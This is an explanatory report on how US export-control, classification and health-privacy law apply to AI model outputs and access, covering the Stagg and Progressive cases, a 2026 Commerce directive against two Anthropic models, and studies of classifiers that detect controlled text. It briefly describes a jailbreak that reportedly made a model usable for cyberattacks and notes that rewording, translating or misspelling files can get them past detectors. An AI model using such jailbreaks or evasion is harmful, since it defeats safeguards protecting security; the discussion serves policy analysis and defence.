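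In 2015 the State Department proposed a rule under which material published without government permission would not be in the public domain, and said this was already required. Stagg, P.C., a New York export-control law firm, sued because it wanted to use published examples in lectures and on its website. The department never adopted the proposal. In 2019 Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled that data does not lose public-domain status "solely because it became publicly available without government authorization", as Courthouse News reported. She also saw nothing in the definition of public domain that limited it to printed material. The appeals court agreed that the firm's plans needed no licence (Leval (2020), in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*). A missile drawing in a library book is therefore outside the ITAR even if its author should have asked for approval, but the status of a drawing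 that exists only on an internet forum is less certain.

Some people argue that a model trained on public text can only recombine it, so its replies must be public too. That is a good argument for many replies. The exclusions apply to information however it is worded, so a model that paraphrases a library book has not created anything controlled. The definition of technical data in the Code of Federal Regulations also leaves out scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. Textbooks explain proportional navigation, a standard method of steering a missile towards a moving target, and a chatbot may explain it to anyone.

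The argument fails when the combination contains something that none of the sources did. If a user supplies a particular missile's mass, fin area and sensor delay, and the model calculates control settings for it, the formulas are public but the settings are not. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) makes the same point about biology, where a model trained entirely on public datasets can generate new combinations that may be new controlled information. Just Security quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing such models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". That is a fair description of what companies are trying to build, but someone would still have to compare any one reply with the published literature to determine its status.

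Just Security rejects another argument a provider might make, that a reply is public because anyone can ask the same question. It argues that a reply is individual content for one recipient, while public distribution means distribution to everyone. The comparison with a library supports that view, because a book is on the shelf before the reader arrives, whereas a reply does not exist until someone asks, and the next person may get a different one. If the user later posts the reply on an open website, the EAR exclusion will usually apply from then on, but it does not undo the earlier export.

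Publication does not always end EAR control. Files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remain controlled even after someone posts them online. This includes files written by a model, however widely they are copied.

### Who the exporter is

In a chatbot conversation, the exporter could be the company that trained the model, the company that offers it to the public or the user. A user abroad is the recipient and cannot be the exporter under the EAR, because BIS defines the exporter as a person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" out of the country. Just Security considers it most defensible to treat the company that developed and deployed the model as the exporter. That company decides who gets an account and what safeguards to install. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise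 name the developer or deployer as the party that could be responsible.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "control". An ordinary exporter knows what it is shipping. A model provider controls the service, but a stranger chooses the question, and the provider does not know what the reply will contain until the model has written it. Just Security accepts that this control is imperfect but considers it enough.

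Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Suppose an American start-up builds an engineering assistant on another American company's model and sells it in South Korea. The start-up chooses the customers, while the model's developer runs the computers that send the text, so either could be the exporter. If an engineer in Seoul instead downloads a model's weights and runs the model on a local machine, its reply never crosses a border. Just Security leaves such open-weight models aside because they raise separate issues.

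Just Security also maintains that civil liability is strict, so a provider would be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. Leval, writing for the appeals court in Stagg, noted that the ITAR provision on civil penalties does not mention the exporter's state of mind, but declined to say what follows from that. Criminal penalties require wilfulness, so a single unexpected reply is unlikely to lead to a prison sentence.

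A provider that accepts the exporter's role has to make decisions in seconds that take a specialist hours. It must determine whether the information is controlled and also who is asking for it. In Just Security's examples, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and a transfer to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden. Users can lie about their citizenship and location. Refusals and detectors stop some dangerous requests but cannot determine a user's citizenship. A provider could block every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and chips, but it would lose much of its legitimate business to foreign competitors such as DeepSeek, which work without comparable restrictions.

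The same rules apply inside AI companies. If an employee who is a foreign national tests an unreleased model with few safeguards and obtains controlled information from it, the employer could be responsible for a deemed export. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. Under such a plan, an AI company would log conversations with internal models, screen staff and restrict access.

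Safety testing is especially difficult because testers try to obtain dangerous information, and many of the best biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or European. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the EAR allow companies to share certain biological technologies without a licence with nationals of the Australia Group's 43 members, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR exemptions for close allies, however, do not cover biological agents. A first authorisation can take a month or more, but companies want to finish an evaluation in weeks. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations.

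### Secrets that need a government connection

Under the classification order, information can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and text from a commercial model usually doesn't meet that test. If a hobbyist asks a chatbot to design a listening device, and the design happens to match one in a secret CIA file, the hobbyist's design is not classified even though the file is. The government has other ways to keep private inventions secret. If the hobbyist applies for a patent, for example, officials can impose a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and the ITAR treat information under such an order as technical data.

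Text that a model produces for the government can be classified. If an analyst asks a model on a Secret network to summarise a Secret report, the summary is classified as well. If a defence contractor uses a model to write a new vulnerability study for the Air Force, the study is produced for the government, so an authorised official may classify it. A classified passage from a leaked cable also remains classified if a commercial model has memorised and reproduces it.

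Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is limited to information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf, so a private user's conversation with a chatbot does not produce it. A model's draft of a patient's discharge letter is protected health information (PHI) once the hospital holds it. This applies even if the draft gives the wrong diagnosis, because the HIPAA definition covers information about an identifiable person's health whether or not it is correct.

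### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

Congress defined Restricted Data by subject, so information can qualify without any connection to the government. An accurate new account of how to build a nuclear weapon component could fall within the definition as soon as a model writes it, even on a commercial server where nobody has a clearance. The Department of Energy's rules make this less strict by giving extra protection to what a private person produces without a government contract. The rules predate chatbots and do not settle whether the user or the provider "produced" a reply, but both are normally private, so the protection should apply either way. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons programme, have built a detector for conversations of this kind.

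The government tried to enforce the law against a private author in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from open literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. The Department of Energy considered parts of it Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication. Its lawyers argued that the government could censor even information from public sources if someone combined it in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the United States.

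In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction stopping a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He did not consider the article a construction manual, but he found that it contained essential ideas about the bomb that were not public. He weighed the risk of nuclear war if he wrongly allowed publication against the harm to press freedom if he wrongly stopped it. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions.

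No appeals court ruled on his decision. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article.

One trial judge's preliminary order is weak authority, but the case is unusually similar to a model answering a question. Morland collected public statements, compared them and filled the gaps by inference, roughly as a model with a search tool does. An injunction would work much less well today. The government knew which magazine to sue and had time to go to court before the issue was printed. A chatbot's reply reaches the user in seconds, so an injunction could stop only further copies or future replies.

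### Objections under the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require permission before someone speaks. Requiring an export licence for information looks much like a prior restraint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a brief (EFF, 2015) that publishing technical information, including computer-readable designs, is protected speech, and that speech does not lose protection because foreigners can read it. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Stagg, P.C. (2017) objected that under the ITAR the government can refuse a licence for any reason, has no meaningful deadline and does not have to defend its decision before a judge.

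Courts have neither accepted nor clearly rejected these arguments. The EFF brief concerned Defense Distributed, a company that posted files for 3D-printed guns. A trial judge refused to let the company keep posting them during the case. The appeals court upheld that refusal because of the public interest in national defence and security, but did not decide whether the ITAR were constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Stagg's petition in 2018. When the case returned to the appeals court two years later, the judges found that the ITAR did not cover the firm's plans and dismissed the constitutional claims as moot.

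A model's reply also raises the question of whose speech it is. A model has no constitutional rights, but its provider could claim to speak through the model it designed, or the user could rely on the right to receive information, which American courts have long recognised. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment may give model outputs "some degree of protection".

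The user's First Amendment claim is probably the stronger one when the user is an American asking about published science. It is weakest for a foreign user abroad, who generally has no First Amendment rights and is the kind of recipient the export rules are mainly meant to exclude.

### Harmless facts that add up to something sensitive

Compilation is the hardest case. For example, a model with a search tool might read conference papers, patents and parts catalogues that are all public, and work out how to build a military radar component that no single source describes.

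In 2013 the State Department confirmed that using public information is not a "defense service", the ITAR term for technical help to foreigners. But it added, in a notice that Leval quotes, that anyone who combines public data for use with a defense article will usually draw on proprietary information or produce "a data set that itself is not in the public domain". On that view, the model's radar design is probably technical data.

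The Stagg case supports the opposite view, but only weakly. The firm wanted to "aggregate and modify" public information for its lectures, and the appeals court held that its plans needed no licence. But the firm never revealed what the information was and did not claim to hold any unpublished technical data. The ruling is much more helpful to someone who sets published items side by side than to a provider whose model has worked out how the items fit together in a weapon.

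If the component is instead a dual-use item under the EAR, the definition of "required" limits which technology is controlled. In BIS's example, a product is controlled only if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Production techniques A, B and C together achieve no more than 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required" technology, because they are peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. Ordinary steps in a model's reply therefore do not become controlled just because the reply also includes a sensitive one. If D and E have been published, they are not controlled either. Anything new that the model has added may still be controlled, such as a way to make D and E work together, if that is what brings the product to 400 MHz.

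If the subject were a nuclear weapon instead of the radar, the government's argument in the *Progressive* case would apply directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is not a complete defence that each fact came from a public source.

The order on classified information expressly covers compilations, but it still requires a government connection. A contractor who asks a model to combine public shipping notices, job advertisements and satellite photographs into a study of submarine movements for the Navy may end up with a classified document, while a blogger who gives a commercial chatbot the same request will not, even if the two texts are identical. An unclassified compilation made for the government can still be CUI if it fits one of the registry's categories.

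Health information can become sensitive when it is combined with other information that identifies the patient. For example, a hospital may release a record without names, and a model may match it to a newspaper report of a road accident. If the hospital makes that match, the record becomes PHI again and HIPAA's limits apply. HIPAA does not apply to a neighbour who makes the same match with a chatbot, although the patient loses just as much privacy.

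Governments can also restrict help with a forbidden purpose, even when the information itself is not controlled. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that BIS can notify a company that an otherwise uncontrolled item needs a licence because of how someone may use it. The EAR also forbid Americans to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A provider that knew a customer was building such a weapon could not safely assume that its replies were lawful just because every fact in them was public. Most providers have no such knowledge about most users, so these rules matter mainly after a warning. British law has a similar test. According to Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, a barrister's analysis, an AI system may need a licence if the exporter knows or suspects that its outputs could support a programme to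 build weapons of mass destruction.

### Official guidance on model outputs

Just Security reported that neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs by late 2025. It is unclear whether either has done so since. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which required a licence for foreign access to certain models but did not address whether individual replies are controlled.

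Just Security recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that no filter will be perfect, and consider whether foreign models can already provide the same information. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower change. They would create an exception for approved organisations that test models for biological risks, limit which foreign nationals may take part, and require records that the government can inspect.

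A provider can ask BIS for a ruling on a particular text, but BIS states that its classifications and advisory opinions are not determinations that an item is "subject to the EAR". A provider could therefore submit a sample reply, learn which entry on the control list it would fall under, and still not know whether the exclusion for published information applies.

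## When access to a model is treated as an export

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models. The requirement applied whatever the person typed and whatever the models replied, so Anthropic needed a licence whether a Canadian wanted help with a cover letter or with breaking into a computer network.

### Weights, remote use and outputs

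An export rule for AI could control a model's weights, use of the model over the internet, or particular replies. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy without the provider's detectors or account checks. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary foreign users. The controls would mainly affect the provider's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needs to make the model safer.

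A rule on remote use restricts access to a model as a service. The user sends a prompt and gets text back, but does not receive the weights or source code. Such a rule blocks harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, whereas a rule on outputs would cover only replies that contain controlled information.

The United States first tried to control model weights. On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) published the "AI Diffusion Rule". It covered advanced chips and the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule sorted countries into three tiers. It exempted the first from licensing, presumed approval of license applications for the second and presumed refusal for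 the third, which included China.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it has not enforced. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, though lawyers often describe it as rescinded, and BIS planned to remove it formally by the end of September. Mayer Brown pointed out that the rule did not say whether a model, as opposed to its weights, counts as "technology".

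### The directive of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

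On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties.

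The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

A second letter, on June 26, allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. In a third letter, on June 30, he told Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

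### "Is informed" letters

BIS can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, rather than leaving the company to work that out itself. It does this in an "is informed" letter, named after the wording of the regulations, under which a licence requirement applies once BIS has informed the exporter of it. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first.

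Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has used the letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule. BIS sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia in 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2026). Those letters covered physical goods and a known destination, while the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person in the world, a scope Just Security called unprecedented.

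Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis to see such a risk, but knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on that basis. A worldwide requirement would be easier to defend if the concern was that a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Canada. The letter did not give this or any other reason why the restrictions were necessary.

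The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for identifying such technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July, saying that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of the letters in general, but it does not show that a letter can replace the process in the 2018 act.

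It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", since the letter did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. The EAR definition mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before general-purpose language models existed.

### Why lawyers thought remote use was not an export

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on someone else's computers is not an export, provided the user receives no technology or source code. An advisory opinion is a reply to one company's question and has less force than a regulation. But according to Mayer Brown, cloud companies relied on these three for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

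Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat it as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The bill is suggestive at most, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

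Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases its argument on the text of the regulations. An export to a foreign national inside the United States occurs only if someone releases technology or source code to that person, and under BIS's 2016 explanation, a release has to reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees answers and learns almost nothing about how the model works. If this is right, the Commerce Department had no authority to stop a French engineer in Boston from using the model.

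The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, remote use starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed export rule. This is a strong answer for foreign nationals inside the United States but less helpful for users abroad, because the exclusion does not cover object code sent out of the country. For users abroad, the better argument is that the provider does not send them a program.

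Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have used the EAR exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic sells access to its models and doesn't let the public copy them.

Another way around the problem is to treat individual replies as the controlled technology, since a reply clearly reaches the user. However, the letter named the two models and did not mention their outputs. Treasury sanctions are another option, and those against Russia already cover some cloud services. But sanctions rest on a different statute, which bars restrictions on "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify.

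Rozenshtein still found the order's legal basis plausible on its face. He thought a ban on all foreign use would have to be justified as preventive, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous replies from foreign users. The order's legality therefore depended partly on a technical dispute about those safeguards.

### What the government and Anthropic said

The dispute concerned a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one in Fable 5. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) accused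 the company of not taking the request seriously. Kessler told the House that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its behaviour. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and says the technique turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

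Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, cutting off foreign users from Fable 5 kept little from them, since they could get the same help from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the officials who spoke publicly offered no equally specific rebuttal. Fox Business reported a more serious claim, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denied that the reported technique did this.

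Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, though. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

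### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new detector to catch the technique described in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old safeguards did. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

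The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It committed to reporting significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, supplying staff and computing power for joint research, and working on a voluntary security standard for the industry. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

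None of these measures, including the new detector, distinguishes foreign users from Americans. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. The Commerce Department had used a rule about who may receive technology to get changes in how a model behaves for everyone. This suggests that nationality was more the legal basis for intervening than the source of the concern.

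### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, which builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 the company sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking the court to cancel the directive. The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

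Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the model and its replies were informational materials. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court appears to have ruled on any of Legion's arguments. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing.

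### China's draft controls

China has proposed treating remote use very differently. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model in a data centre in Singapore, but not to let users in Singapore query the model on servers in China.

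Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese approach is much easier to apply, because a company knows where it has installed a model but often does not know who is using it. It also lets the company earn money from foreign customers while keeping control of the technology. The draft is weaker at preventing misuse, which the ministry gave as one of its aims, because a foreign hacker can misuse a model through a website without having a copy of it. American officials said they saw this danger in Fable 5.

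### Remote access after June 2026

In practice, the Commerce Department can cut off remote access to a model with a single letter, if the provider complies. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that BIS could restrict the spread of a company's models if the company ignored the process in the June executive order, according to S&P Global. That process is formally voluntary, but a company that declines to take part risks a similar letter.

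The legal position is much less clear. The department withdrew the licence requirement before any court had examined it, the older opinions on cloud software weigh against treating access as an export, and BIS's November rule on remote access is mainly about chips. Mayer Brown suggests that if BIS wanted a general control on models, it could put them in a temporary category on its control list and publish the technical thresholds. Developers would then know before a release whether their model was covered.

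Any such control would also raise the problem that made Anthropic shut down both models. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not the user's citizenship. Even a passport isn't enough, because an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person under the EAR. The provider would also need to check immigration status and keep those records up to date for millions of people. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The policy would allow such checks, but it is not evidence that Anthropic has a system that can do them.

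Access restrictions are harder to enforce when a company builds a model into its own software, because the provider usually sees the company's account and not the people making the requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises customers to find every internal tool, automated workflow and agent that could send requests to a restricted model, and to check which foreign employees or contractors can use them. Employees might not know which model they are using, since some products switch to the newest one automatically.

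The June 26 letter avoided most of this by approving whole organisations together with their foreign staff. That works for a few hundred known institutions, such as power companies and banks, but not for a consumer service. It also leaves a small company like Legion dependent on getting onto the government's list.

Employers that screen their own staff also risk breaking American immigration law, which generally forbids them to treat permanent residents and refugees worse than citizens in hiring. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle federal allegations that its export compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers.

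A rule on access to models would add to the document restrictions that companies handling controlled information already face. A missile manufacturer can now withhold technical data from a Canadian engineer but still let them use a chatbot for ordinary correspondence. Under a directive like the one of June 12, the manufacturer would have to block the engineer from the model entirely, even on a computer that held no technical data.

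## Whether models can recognise controlled content

A provider that wants to serve some foreign users has to identify which conversations involve controlled information. So does a missile manufacturer that lets staff use a chatbot but wants to keep technical data out of it. Researchers have tested language models and other programs as detectors. The results range from near perfect to poor, in large part because the tests measure three different abilities.

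### Markings, subjects and legal status

Reading a marking is the easiest task. Ordinary code can do it on a legible page, but it misses passages copied without their markings and wrongly flags training leaflets that show what a marking looks like.

Recognising a sensitive subject is harder than detecting a marking. A program has to identify that an unmarked paragraph describes how to align a missile's seeker, or that an informal email contains a patient's diagnosis. Language models should be good at this, because their training data includes a great deal of text about missiles and diagnoses.

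Judging a text's legal status means deciding whether a particular person may have it on a particular computer. A University of Maryland laboratory that develops declassification tools for the Defense Department separates this judgment from easier work. In slides for the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB, 2024), it proposes one step to check for markings and another to look for unmarked nuclear or intelligence information. Software could apply a few rules alone, such as those that depend on a single keyword. The laboratory expects that rules that depend on context will always need a human reviewer, with software finding the relevant passages.

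Whether technical data can legally be shared can depend on who receives it, which a model may be unable to tell from the text alone. If an engineer in Ohio emails an unmarked paragraph of technical data about a missile seeker to an American colleague in Texas, that is not an export. Showing the same paragraph to a Canadian colleague at the next desk is an export and needs a licence or an exemption. Sending it to a customer in Russia is almost certainly a crime. A detector that receives only the paragraph has the same input each time, so any single answer will be wrong in at least one case, and a larger model would not fix this.

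Whether controlled content may be shared depends as much on the computer system as on the recipient. In March, ISOO (2026) issued guidance to federal agencies that bars staff from entering classified information or CUI into AI systems connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. An analyst who may give a Secret paragraph to a model on an accredited Secret network therefore may not give it to the same model on the public internet. ISOO tells agencies to assess the system with their security, records and technology staff.

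An organisation could give the model the missing facts along with the text, if it has verified them. But if a personnel database already holds an employee's citizenship, a simple access rule can check it without a language model. Other facts, such as whether the information is already public, are harder to supply.

A detector can still help by flagging text that deserves a closer look. Most published experiments measure how well programs do this.

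### TorchSight

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes TorchSight, a detector that runs on an organisation's own machines, so a company doesn't have to upload a document to a cloud service to find out whether it may upload it. Dobrovolskyi built it by further training Qwen 3.5, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, on 78,358 examples. TorchSight sorts documents into seven categories: personal data, credentials such as passwords, financial records, medical records, malicious content, safe documents and "confidential" documents. The confidential category includes classified papers, military orders and weapons systems.

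The main test had 1,000 documents, of which 250 were safe and 100 were confidential.

| Program | Correct category, all documents | Correct category, "confidential" documents | False alarms on safe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchSight (tuned Qwen) | 95.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 61% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 99% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 100% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 85% | 63.2% |
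| 48 search patterns, no model | 52.7% | 0% | 12.8% |

GPT-5 and TorchSight both found every confidential document, but GPT-5 also flagged almost half of the harmless ones. A company that blocked everything GPT-5 flagged would stop a lot of ordinary work, and its staff would soon look for a way around the filter.

Before the extra training, the Qwen model scored 86.3% on the seven categories but only 19.0% when it had to choose among 51 subcategories. Training raised the subcategory score to 48.2%. Dobrovolskyi concludes that the training mainly taught the model to keep to the prescribed list of labels. GPT-5 scored 11.6% on the subcategories, partly because it made up labels.

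Oddly, an untuned 27-billion-parameter model beat all four commercial ones. Dobrovolskyi gave every program the same instructions he had used to train TorchSight, and he accepts that instructions written for each commercial model might have narrowed the gap. The commercial models also date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The comparison is better evidence that a small local model can do this kind of sorting than that a large one can't.

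The most serious weakness is that the "classified" documents in the test are synthetic, and the person who wrote them also put together the training set, well over half of which is machine-generated. A perfect score on these documents may mean that TorchSight has learned what its author thinks classified documents look like. Real ones can be as dull as a list of radio frequencies or a travel schedule. The search patterns' score of zero doesn't show that the test documents lacked telltale markings, because Dobrovolskyi wrote the patterns to find things like passwords and card numbers.

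A second test used 500 real documents, including clinical transcripts, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and phishing messages. TorchSight scored 93.8% and the best commercial model 86.4%. None of the 500 was classified. Dobrovolskyi explains that classified content is unpublished by definition, but governments have declassified many documents and leakers have posted others.

Two reviewers also relabelled 200 of the test documents without seeing the original answers. TorchSight's answers had differed from the answer key on 25 of these, and the reviewers agreed with TorchSight's answer in 15 cases. An answer key with that many mistakes cannot reliably separate programs with similar scores. Dobrovolskyi gives TorchSight's corrected accuracy as 90.8% on 195 documents, which is hard to reconcile with these counts, because the ten remaining errors would put it at about 95%.

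The program also reads only the first 6,000 characters of a file, or two to three pages, so it would miss a sensitive appendix at the end of a long report.

### Real documents with the markings removed

Researchers who use real government documents have to hide the classification markings first, or a program can read the answer directly from them. Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, used 14 search patterns to remove the markings from 9,005 leaked American diplomatic cables and 24,706 declassified documents from the State Department's historical series. They then had their program predict each document's original classification level.

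The program, which adapts DeBERTa, a relatively small language model that can label text but does not hold conversations, labelled 96.1% of the cables and 92.1% of the historical papers correctly. Three chatbot-style models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did far worse, even after training on the same material, and the best result among them was 64.5%. This ranking is the reverse of Dobrovolskyi's, in which a tuned chatbot-style model did best. The three models were much smaller than his and came from older generations, so their scores are a poor guide to what a leading model could do in 2026.

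Gelbard and Hamilton, in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, got weaker results from a similar program at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 2025. They used declassified documents from the Digital National Security Archive, many of which contained scanning errors. Their best program identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower level, so anyone who relied on its labels would have put those documents on the wrong network.

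High scores in these studies also need careful interpretation, because the programs learn to predict what officials did decades ago, including when they classified too much. Gelbard and Hamilton warn that the human labels are uncertain. A program could do well by learning that embassies usually marked reports on arms talks Secret, without assessing what harm disclosure would cause. It might then do badly on documents about a new weapon or a new war.

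All of these scores come from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the detector. Sariçiçek and Dener describe an earlier experiment in which small changes to the spelling of sensitive documents cut one neural network's accuracy from nearly perfect to 55%. Another program, which corrected the spelling before judging the document, lost much less accuracy. An employee who wants to get a file past a filter has many other options, such as translating or rewording it.

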